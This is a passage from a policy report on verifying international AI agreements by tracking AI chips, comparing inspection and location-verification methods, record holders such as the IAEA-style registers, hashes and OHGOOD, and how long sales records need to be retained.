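Avellar suggests that the company send its inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and its receiving logs before an on-site inspection. The inspectors then check a random sample of chips against these records and take photographs that record the time and place. They should also test whether the machines work and check the labels for tampering, to guard against the kind of substitute equipment that prosecutors allege in the 2026 Supermicro indictment.

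Even without serial numbers, inspectors can spot a discrepancy if the sales records show 20,000 chips at an address and the building has room for only 2,000. Avellar rates on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive and intrusive, and the proposal reserves it for high-risk exports.

Inspecting a data center by video is cheaper than inspecting it in person. The data center can install fixed cameras, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does to watch nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera around at the auditor's direction. A company could use AI to fake the video in real time, but an auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar rates both kinds of video check as moderately effective.

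Avellar also proposes asking owners to send in chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Inspectors would not have to travel, but the offices would need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica. Under an agreement between rivals, the chips would presumably have to go to a neutral office, since China is unlikely to send its chips to a US embassy.

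All these methods work best at sites the auditors already know about. Avellar recounts that the IAEA at first relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Afterwards, it began to plan its inspections around everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. For chips, sellers' records could provide much of this broader information, because they can list buyers who have declared nothing.

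### Signals from the chip and CSET's comparison

Inspectors cannot visit every data center each month, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The most thorough recent comparison of these methods is a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report.

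CSET compared five ways to verify a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite positioning, the networks that a chip connects to, or the signal delay between the chip and a trusted server, which CSET calls ping-based location verification. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

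The researchers then compared the costs of the two acceptable methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use signals for most chips, with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar recommends a similar combination, with signals as a first check and visits when something looks wrong.

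The table sets CSET's verdicts beside Avellar's ratings.

| Method | CSET: meets all four criteria? | Avellar: effectiveness | Main use in a treaty audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Not among the five methods | Low | Finding where records disagree |
| Physical inspection | Yes | High | Confirming that a chip is real and present |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High | Checking a few chips without travel |
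| Video inspection | No | Medium | Following up on an earlier visit |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated | Showing when chips arrived and left |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High | Checking many running chips often |

The two studies disagree most about mail-in inspections. Avellar thinks a short deadline can show that a chip was already in the right country, while CSET does not consider the method secure enough. CSET seems to have the better case if smugglers are well organized, since a courier can fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in a few hours. Avellar would require owners to use an established shipping company, which reduces this risk, but someone could still fly the chip in and then mail it locally.

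Inventories can still be useful to auditors, even though CSET rejects inventory tools. An inventory is the company's own account of what it has, so auditors need other evidence to verify it. They can compare this dated statement with the sellers' records and with what inspectors find.

The cost simulation measured how many diverted chips each dollar would find, which may also matter less for a treaty than for export controls. A government that suspects a rival of building a secret cluster may be willing to pay more for evidence it trusts. China might not trust the results if Nvidia ran the servers that measured the signals. Avellar points out that anyone who gained control of such a server could falsify the measurements directly. Each side could run its own servers, which would raise the cost but probably not by enough to change the comparison.

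Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Tech Times, reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location signals at about 20 miles at best. This is enough to show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but not which of two nearby data centers it is in. An agreement that required chips to stay in particular buildings would also need inspectors or cameras.

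An operator can make a chip's location even less certain by delaying its replies. But this tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, as AI Frontiers notes, so it may attract inspectors' attention. Stealing the chip's secret key may be worse, because another device could then answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying the chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. For an audit, the method would need to work on hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, and for years as they age.

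The existing systems cover only a small part of the world's chips. Nvidia says its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The software relies on signed identity checks that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times. Auditors would have to check H100s and other older chips in some other way, unless Nvidia extended the checks to them.

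A correct location also does not show who is using a chip. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that two chips in Singapore could look the same to a location check even if one served an American firm's cloud customers and the other trained models for a middleman linked to China. The article uses this as an argument against location tracking in general. The limitation is less of a problem for a stock balance, because auditors first need to establish that the chip exists and is where its owner declared it. They would need customer records and other checks to find out what it is computing.

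Sellers' records can help identify chips that signals cannot reach, because the records list the serial numbers of chips that should respond. Many of the chips that don't respond will be broken, in storage or too old for the system. But if 5,000 chips from the same order have never responded, inspectors have a good reason to visit the buyer.

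## Who should hold the records

Auditors can compare a declaration with old sales records only if someone has kept those records safe and unchanged for years. The companies could keep the records themselves, or they could send them to a national regulator or an international body. Companies and states could also keep the data but leave hashes or sealed copies with an outside party, so that any later change would be detectable.

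A dispute between the United States and China is a good test of these arrangements, because neither country would take the other's word. Suppose both have joined an agreement. In 2031 the United States declares 40 million AI chips, based on Nvidia's sales files, and China declares 6 million, based on the files of Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips. China suspects that Nvidia left out 400,000 chips it sold to a military contractor. The United States suspects that Huawei left out 300,000 that went to a state laboratory. (These numbers are invented.)

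The table shows what could go wrong with each holder.

| Who holds the records | If the holder fails | If hackers get in | If the holder changes its policy | If a rival state distrusts the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | Its files go to a liquidator or disappear | They learn one company's customers | It deletes whatever the law allows | The rival cannot tell whether someone has altered the files |
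| National regulator | The country loses its only full list, though companies may still have the originals | They get a map of the country's chips | A new government can stop collecting reports or close the archive | The rival has to trust the government it wants to check |
| International body | Every member loses the shared list | They get a map of all members' chips | A powerful member can block its work or stop paying | The rival may suspect the staff or the voting rules |
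| Companies and states, with hashes or sealed copies outside | Other parties can hold the same hash | They learn nothing from hashes, and need a key to read sealed copies | The owner can refuse to open its file but cannot secretly rewrite it | The rival can keep the hash itself |

### Files that stay with the companies

If Nvidia had the only copy of its sales files, China would have to ask the US government to obtain them, and could not tell whether Nvidia had removed a contractor's order beforehand. But China could look for traces of the order in the files of TSMC and of server builders and distributors in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

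The United States would have a harder time getting records of Huawei's chips. If Chinese companies make, sell and buy most of these chips inside China, the Chinese government has power over nearly all the records. Leaving records with companies therefore favors the country whose chip industry depends least on foreign companies.

US firearms tracing already works this way. Licensed dealers record each gun's serial number and buyer, and keep those records themselves. When the police find a gun at a crime scene, they send its serial number to a tracing center at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The center asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer for the name of the first customer. The dealer has 24 hours to answer. The trace often ends with that customer, because federal law generally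 doesn't require a record when one private owner sells a gun to another.

The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 bars ATF from making new rules that would move dealers' records to a government facility or create a register of guns or their owners. However, dealers that close for good must send their records to ATF. The agency has collected hundreds of millions of records this way, but Congress does not let it search them electronically by a buyer's name.

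A similar system for chips could trace a single chip that turned up in the wrong place, but it would be very poor at counting how many chips a company owns. The gun system is limited in this way because Congress did not want the government to be able to list every gun a person owns, whereas treaty inspectors would want such a list of each company's chips. The rule for closed dealers is worth copying, since it would save the files of bankrupt resellers without creating a central register of active ones. The privacy objection is also weaker for chips, because companies own nearly all of them. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting tracking to the types or quantities of chips that raise few privacy concerns for individuals.

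### National registers with international auditors

The IAEA does not keep the main accounts of the world's nuclear material. An IAEA article explains that when governments designed the present system in 1970, the basic idea was that international inspection would build on the work of a national organization in each state. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls nuclear material accounting a cornerstone of both the national and the international work.

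Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for agreements with individual states, a state divides its nuclear facilities into "material balance areas" and records what enters each one, what leaves and what remains. It also has to examine differences between what a shipper says it sent and what the receiver measured. The state reports these figures to the IAEA, whose inspectors take their own measurements. The IAEA then states how much material in each area is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

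BIS could keep the US chip register and a Chinese ministry could keep the Chinese one, with international inspectors auditing both. The inspectors could pick entries from the US register and ask to see the chips. This would expose false entries, but it wouldn't reveal the 400,000 chips that the register omitted.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. In 1995 the IAEA's board reiterated that inspections should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013). Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under basic inspection agreements. Yet no state is known to have diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under these agreements. State-run accounts therefore seem fairly reliable for declared material when outsiders audit them, but finding hidden stocks requires other evidence.

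This precedent is seriously limited because the model agreement is for states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept IAEA inspections only at civilian facilities that they choose to offer, so the IAEA has never audited the full nuclear stock of either country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better match, because both countries are full members and let international inspectors into their chemical plants. Each member has a national authority that reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but most companies send their declarations to BIS. BIS, which would probably hold the US chip records, therefore already collects companies' confidential data for an international inspectorate.

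Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and the state that supplies a document chooses one of three secrecy levels for it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A special commission settles disputes about leaks, but the annex says the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. Under a similar rule, a chip company whose customer list was leaked might have trouble getting compensation.

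Rules protecting trade secrets can affect whether an industry accepts inspections. The main US chemical industry association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the same decade, US drug companies lobbied against an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Other differences between the two industries may partly explain why they responded differently, but chip companies would probably want to see the secrecy rules before they agreed to anything.

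A national register also has weaknesses that auditors cannot fix. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A new president can end a reporting requirement, as happened with the 2023 order on large computing clusters. And if China believes Washington told Nvidia to hide a sale, it will not be reassured by a copy of Nvidia's records held by the Commerce Department.

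### Giving the rival a copy

The United States and Russia dealt with their distrust by each keeping their own records and giving the other a copy, under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty's extensive database listed the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The two countries notified each other of changes and used inspections to confirm the data.

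Some of these notifications resemble entries in a chip record. A form published by the US Department of Defense for new prototype missiles has fields for the missile's unique identifier, its location and the date of the change. The earlier START treaty of 1991 used identifiers for mobile missiles. The US Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines them as non-repeating production numbers that the missile's owner applies with its own technology. Neither side had to let the other attach a device to its missiles. The US Department of State's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists the notifications of these numbers as "non-releasable", so the other side could see them but the public could not.

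Suppose the United States and China had exchanged chip registers every three months since 2027. If 400,000 serial numbers disappeared from the US register in 2030, China would notice, because it would still have the older copies. But to find chips that had never been in the register, it would need production figures or the files of companies in other countries.

The exchange also leaves both sides with data if the agreement collapses. The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the extension ended in February 2026. New data stopped flowing, but neither side could take back what it had already sent. That helps a verifier, but it also gives a cautious government a good reason to send as little as possible.

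Registering chips would be a much larger job than registering missiles. New START limited each side to 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, while the US chip register in this example would have 40 million entries. Computers can easily compare lists that long, but chips change hands far more often than missiles. A chip register would also reveal to a rival state what private companies had bought, whereas a missile register describes government property.

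### An international register

The most detailed plan for running an international register is called OHGOOD, short for "Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database". A non-profit body would record when chips were made, sold, rented out and destroyed. It would check each company's identity when the company opened an account and require it to name the people who ultimately control it. Buyers would have to confirm each purchase, and reports would be due within about seven days. The register would stop tracking chips sold to low-risk buyers, such as people who wanted them for video games, but would keep the retailer's order number.

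OHGOOD would pay owners to keep their entries accurate. A chip's maker would deposit perhaps 5 percent of the price, and whoever owned the chip would receive that money in yearly installments over five years. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000 and each payment $400. If nobody claimed the payments, the register's operator would ask the last known owner where the chip was. Some owners could also lose part of their deposits if a random check found mistakes.

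The deposit needs only a few chip makers to cooperate, so it could start before most governments had signed anything. It would be much less useful in the test case, because a government that wanted to hide 300,000 chips could easily afford to give up $600 million in deposits, or could have someone claim the payments under a false name.

The plan offers several levels of access, from letting each state see only its own chips to publishing everything, with full publication as the suggested default. Publication would let researchers and journalists look for mistakes and let China read the US entries without permission. But the United States is unlikely to publish a list of chips at military contractors. Even according to the plan, exact locations may have to stay secret.

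Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Pause Button" paper proposes two registers. Chip makers and factories would report their production, technical specifications and sales to a global supply registry. A separate ownership database would record what happened to each chip afterwards. International technical bodies, modeled on organizations such as the IAEA, would run both.

The body that kept the ownership database might have no power over governments. It would set standards and warn national regulators, which could then withhold export licenses, software updates or chip-making tools. Certified auditors would visit large data centers, and software would check for contradictions, such as a chip registered by a laboratory in one region but reporting from another.

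Keeping production records separate from ownership records would help in the dispute over Huawei. If the supply registry showed that factories had made 300,000 more chips than Huawei's files accounted for, the United States would have good evidence of a gap without seeing any customer's name. Inspectors would need access to the factories for this to work, because a false production report would hide the gap. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a custody system could become symbolic without routine and credible checks.

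The factories that make Nvidia's chips are mostly in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most explicit rules on who could see an international archive. Its Coalition Technical Body would receive all registers and inspection results and would have to pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which would then reach their own conclusions. By contrast, the IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with other states, apart from limited information for its governing board.

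Passing on all the data means China would not have to trust the body's staff to judge Nvidia's files fairly. But the two countries would also make up the initial Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspecting a suspected undeclared site would need the consent of both, so the United States could block a visit to the contractor's data center and China could block one to the state laboratory. Each would see the other's refusal, which might be its best evidence that an undeclared site existed.

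International bodies are also attractive targets. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to the headquarters. Russia was a member of the OPCW at the time and still is. Designers of an international chip archive should expect member states to try to break into it.

### Hashes and sealed copies

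Depositing hashes of sales records with outside parties can reduce the need to trust any one holder. Suppose that, starting in 2027, Nvidia sends the Chinese government a hash of its full sales file every three months, and Huawei sends one to the US government. In 2031, China could check any entries Nvidia disclosed against the hashes it already held.

If China got a list of serial numbers from the factories in Taiwan, it could use that list to choose which entries to check. A few hundred random checks would probably include at least one of the missing chips. Nvidia would then have to show a sale to the contractor, produce an entry that was false from the start, or refuse to answer. A false entry could pass only if the contractor and the server builder had prepared matching papers years earlier.

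The method would be weaker against Huawei if its chips came from factories in China, because the United States would have no independent list to choose from. Early hashes from the factories would help somewhat, because the factories would also have to commit to their numbers before anyone knew what the dispute would be about. International monitoring of production would help much more.

It hardly matters which outside party holds a hash of the records. Nvidia could give the same hash to China, the United Nations and a newspaper, and any of them could later check the records against it. Nvidia would have to choose more carefully who holds an encrypted copy, because a thief could keep the file for years and wait for someone to leak the key or break the encryption. Nvidia could reduce this risk by dividing the key among itself, the US government and a neutral party, so that any two of them could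 open the file. If Nvidia went bankrupt, the other two could still read it. But if Nvidia and the US government both refused, the neutral party could not open the file alone.

Any arrangement that depends on a country's consent can fail if that country refuses, and Shavit points out that verification would need the continuing consent of the country being checked. Outside deposits at least make a refusal easy to recognize. If only Nvidia had its files, it could hand over an edited version and appear to cooperate. After an early deposit, it could give China only the original entry or no valid answer.

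The most practical arrangement is probably for national regulators to hold the detailed registers, companies to keep the original documents, and both to deposit hashes of these records abroad. If governments later reached an agreement, its inspectors would audit the registers much as the IAEA audits nuclear accounts. The main advantage is that companies and governments could start depositing hashes before agreeing on who should be allowed to see the data.

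### Trade secrets and the map of data centers

A competitor can learn from a sales file who Nvidia's customers are, how much they buy and what discounts they get. Most of this isn't needed to count chips. A register doesn't need prices, and an auditor can usually do without the rest of the contract. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that declarations of who owns computing power are less sensitive than declarations of how they use it. It also treats a chip registry as only one way to report ownership, although listing individual chips makes verification easier.

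Auditors who need a sensitive document may be able to read it where it is kept. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state keep its most sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can read it and come back to it later. Chinese inspectors could read an Nvidia contract in a closed room in California and leave with only the serial numbers. The United States would still worry about espionage. Under the IAEA model, a state can reject individual inspectors, but the agency's governing board may step in if repeated refusals impede inspections.

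The locations are harder to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. An enemy could use a complete register to choose which buildings to bomb, power lines to cut and networks to attack, whereas one company's address list shows only a few sites.

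Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both get the locations in every register, and members could, as a last resort, sabotage or attack chip facilities to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues see it as a benefit that chips gathered in declared facilities would be easier to disable. A government that doubted its rival's intentions would probably see the register as a list of targets.

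Declaring data centers with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents would give away little, because rivals can probably find them anyway. Declaring smaller or military sites would reveal more, so the register could give only their region and number of chips, and keep each address sealed until inspectors chose that site. OHGOOD's plan warns that thieves might target new shipments by combining a public register with ship and flight data. Publishing entries only after delivery would largely prevent this.

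The IAEA's model agreement for nuclear inspections lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its commitments allow. The state must tell the IAEA the total quantity but does not have to reveal classified details of the activity. A similar rule for chips would let the Pentagon report that it had, say, 50,000 chips without saying where they were.

That exemption would be dangerous in an agreement that limited training runs, because 50,000 H100s could finish a run prohibited by the draft treaty in about six hours. The military would have to accept some other check, such as inspectors who could see how the chips were connected but not what data they processed. Without such a check, China's complaint about the contractor would remain unresolved even if the United States admitted to all 400,000 chips.

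### Which international bodies could do it

As of December 2026, no international body is responsible for holding AI chip records. The IAEA and the OPCW have relevant experience, but their treaties do not cover chips. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel assesses research and does not carry out inspections. AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries have formed a network to work on testing AI models. Belfield suggests that this network could grow into an International AI Agency, with a separate Secure Chips Agreement that would allow chip exports only to countries that met its standards.

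The table compares the main proposals for an international holder.

| Proposed holder | Who would control it | What it would hold | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's consortium | A group of governments | A directory of chips and owners | Not specified in detail; all sides would have to trust it |
| OHGOOD | A non-profit organization | Owners, sales, rentals and destruction | The public by default, with possible limits on locations |
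| "Pause Button" bodies | International technical bodies | Production and sales in one register, later owners and locations in another | National regulators would receive at least warnings |
| Coalition Technical Body | The United States and China at first | States' registers of larger groups of chips, and inspection results | The United States and China would receive everything |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and its allies | Transfers and owners of the most advanced chips | Probably the participating governments |

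Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because the US and China are hostile to each other, China objects to export controls, and Western countries fear espionage. An allied agency could hold Nvidia's records safely, but it would lack China's trust and Huawei's files, so it could not settle either side of the 2031 dispute.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board also recognizes that rivals may not find a third party they all trust. It suggests that checks built into the chips could then partly replace one. However, expert views on such checks between states range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

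A new agency would also need time to set inspection rules. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not get its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. At that pace, an agency founded in 2027 would have its rules in 2040, and companies and national governments would have to keep the records until then.

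## How long the records must last

Suppose a US server builder exported a server to a cloud company in Singapore in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* (1996) requires the builder to keep its records for five years, and only a later event that the builder knows about, such as a resale, restarts that period. The table follows the server, assuming that the builder never hears of it again and that governments reach an agreement in 2032.

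| Date | The server | The builder's records |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goes to the cloud company in Singapore | The five years begin |
| March 2028 | Still runs in Singapore | The builder may delete them |
| June 2029 | Goes to a reseller, then to an unknown buyer | The builder does not hear of the sale |
| 2032 | Still runs, but nobody declares it | Inspectors ask for records that may no longer exist |
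| 2034 | Inspectors are still looking for small groups of chips | No change |

Avellar points out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there. In this example, they may not even know that the server went to Singapore.

The first large groups of records are about to reach the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s in 2022. Exporters that know of no later event involving these chips are allowed to delete their records of them during 2027. The same applies in 2028 to records from 2023, when Nvidia sold an estimated 890,000 H100s and 210,000 A800s and H800s. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China after the United States restricted its best chips, so their sales records would be especially useful for checking a Chinese declaration. Nobody knows how many records will disappear, because some sellers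 will keep theirs longer than the law requires and the EAR did not cover every sale.

### What should set the period

A chip's record has to last until inspectors no longer need it. The time required depends on how long the chip works, how long governments take to reach an agreement, and how long inspectors need afterwards.

The time needed for an agreement is the hardest to predict. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, and it took effect ten months after they signed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to enter into force. Talks about AI chips have not begun, so a retention period based on a forecast of how long they will take would be little more than a guess.

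Setting the retention period does not require predicting when an agreement will begin. The safe period is the chip's working life plus the time needed for inspections. Suppose a chip sold in 2027 works for nine years, until 2036, and inspectors need its record for three years after an agreement begins. The safe period is then twelve years, until 2039. Inspectors would need the record until 2034 if the agreement begins in 2031, and until 2038 if it begins in 2035. If it begins in 2040, the chip will no longer work, so they will not need the record.

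The three years allowed for inspections are an assumption. The plan by Scher and colleagues gives governments until Year 2 to register the smallest groups of chips, and inspectors would need more time to follow up any differences.

A chip's records can still matter after the chip is destroyed. If an auditor has the sales record but the owner has thrown away the destruction certificate, the chip will look missing. Companies should therefore keep both documents for the same length of time.

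### How long AI chips work

Estimates of a chip's working life vary widely. In *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, Sayers (2026) puts it at one to three years and blames constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. If that were right, five years of records would be enough for most chips.

The evidence that chips last much longer is better. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the one-to-three-year figure to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are running at full utilization. Google Cloud stopped renting out Nvidia's P100 in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years. According to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason in either case.

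The P100 and V100 ages are counted from each model's launch, but a cloud company may have bought some of its chips years later. The TPU figures are better evidence because they describe the age of the machines themselves. Zeoli also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after that model's launch.

Owners have a good financial reason to keep old chips running. An A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, by Zeoli's figures, and costs about $0.40 an hour in power and data-center space. Rents can also recover. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and an owner that had planned to retire its H100s might well have decided to keep them.

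Nine years is therefore a reasonable working life to plan for, although some chips will last longer.

### Replacement and retirement

The replacement rate that Avellar cites, about 0.45 percent a year, comes from Delta, a research center's computing system in Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied Delta's 448 A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with uncorrectable memory faults. Those six replacements in about 1,340 chip-years give the combined rate. The annual rates were 0.36 percent for the A100s and 0.82 percent for the H100s.

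Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 percent. Delta's chips also ran under fairly easy conditions, with liquid cooling and average utilization of 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s. The count excludes an earlier test period in which staff replaced faulty hardware, and it ended before any chip had been in regular service for more than two and a half years. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often new or old chips fail.

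Some people also cite a much higher failure rate, about 9 percent a year. Zeoli explains that this figure comes from a misreading of a Meta report on training a model with 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the training 220 times in 54 days, but Meta was counting interruptions, not chips it had to replace. Staff can usually fix a memory error by restarting the machine, which then uses spare memory in place of the faulty part.

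Even an exact replacement rate would not show how long chips stay in service, because it covers only chips that fail. Companies also retire working chips, usually thousands at a time, when newer hardware would make better use of the same power and space. At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 96 percent of chips would still work after nine years, but their first owner may have retired all of them by then.

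The difference matters to an auditor because a retired chip may still work perfectly. If its owner sells or stores it instead of scrapping it, a usable chip ends up outside the data center where inspectors would expect to find it. The replacement rate helps estimate how many chips have broken when calculating a stock balance. But it does not imply that records need to last for centuries, and a company's retirement schedule does not prove that its old chips are gone.

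### Accounting life and resale

Company accounts give a third measure of a chip's life, because companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported costs if the company expects to use it for four years, or $5,000 a year if it expects eight. The large cloud companies now assume about six years, according to Zeoli.

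These estimates are controversial because a longer estimated life raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) describes how the companies have repeatedly lengthened their estimates, but is not convinced that the current ones are unreasonable.

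Depreciation is a poor basis for a retention period, whichever side of the accounting debate is right. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warns that old chips that still work do not prove the accounting is right, and that companies may replace chips quickly even when the old ones have kept their value. A chip's book value can fall to zero while the chip is still fast enough to train a model. A company that discarded its purchase records at that point would have kept them for only about six years.

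There is little evidence on the resale of AI chips. Rajgopal describes a small market for used chips in which prices swing with shortages and gluts. The financial newsletter *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that companies rarely dismantle or move a rack after installing it. The credit agreements of three cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, also forbid them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

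That makes the first years of a chip's record simpler, since many chips will stay with one owner in one place. But loans backed by GPUs usually run three to five years, according to Zeoli. Once a company has paid off its loan, it is free to sell the servers. If many do, many chips will be resold for the first time just as the original seller's five years are ending. A seller that doesn't hear of the resale can then delete the only record that links the chip to its first owner.

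### The case for keeping records only briefly

The best argument for a short retention period is that old chips make up very little of the world's computing power. If the total grows by a factor of *g* each year, the chips that existed five years ago can make up at most 1/*g*⁵ of today's total. The real share is lower because some will have broken or been scrapped.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. At that rate, chips over five years old provide at most about 1.6 percent of the total computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now gives a factor of 2.5 a year, which lowers the maximum to about 1.0 percent.

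The new figure measures the computing power that companies sell each quarter, not the amount installed. If sales grew at a steady rate for long enough, the installed total would grow at the same rate. But sales grew about sixfold in 2023 and then slowed, so the installed total has recently grown faster than sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the installed total tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

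| What is growing | Growth per year | Largest possible share for chips over five years old |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total computing power since 2019 (older estimate) | 2.3 times | 1.6 percent |
| Computing power sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.0 percent |
| Computing capacity, November 2026 estimate | 2.6 times | 0.8 percent |
| Installed computing power in 2025 | 3 times | 0.4 percent |

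The choice of estimate hardly affects the argument. AI computing power is growing so fast that a five-year rule would cover about 99 percent of the world's total. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals in *AI Chip Sales* because it expects the effect to be small.

Old chips are a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power, because each new model is faster. In a case Zeoli considers, where the number of installed GPUs grows by 50 percent a year, up to 13 percent of them could be over five years old. An auditor who compares serial numbers would then have no sales record for those chips, even though they would contribute much less than 13 percent of the computing power.

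### What happens if growth stops

The calculation also assumes that growth continues, but an agreement to limit AI might stop it. Suppose computing power grows 2.5 times a year until an agreement halts all sales of new AI chips. On the day sales stop, chips over five years old provide 1.0 percent of total computing power. A year later, this group also includes the chips that were over four years old at the halt. If nobody scraps any chips, the group's share rises quickly.

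| Years after the halt | Share of computing power from chips over five years old |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 percent |
| 1 | 2.6 percent |
| 2 | 6.4 percent |
| 3 | 16 percent |
| 4 | 40 percent |
| 5 | 100 percent |

Five years after the halt, even the newest chips would be five years old, so under the present rule companies could have deleted the sales record of every chip with no later known event. Inspectors would have copied many of these records before then, but probably not those of undeclared chips, which they would still be looking for.

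A halt would also keep each year's chips at the same share of the total, because there would be no new chips. Chips from 2027 would make up as much of the total in 2036 as in 2032, apart from any that had broken. Gaps in their records would matter most if the agreement then required deep cuts.

An agreement might instead allow companies to keep making and selling chips under supervision. Chips made before the agreement would then continue to shrink as a share of the total. But inspectors could register each new chip at the factory, so most of the remaining uncertainty would be about the older chips, and the old records would still be the main way to find them.

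Growth could also slow without an agreement. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing quickly after 2026. If growth in computing power fell to 1.5 times a year and stayed there, chips over five years old could eventually make up 13 percent of the total. The argument for short retention therefore holds while the present boom lasts, but a record-keeping law also has to work afterward.

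### Periods in other regimes

The rules for sanctions, nuclear material, weapons and medicines set very different periods, mostly because they serve different purposes.

US sanctions rules are the closest parallel to export controls. Section 501.601 of the Treasury Department's regulations requires anyone involved in a covered transaction to keep a full record of it for at least ten years. The Treasury doubled the period from five years in March 2025, after Congress doubled the time the government has to bring a sanctions case. Anyone holding property frozen under the sanctions must keep the records for as long as it stays frozen and for ten years after its release.

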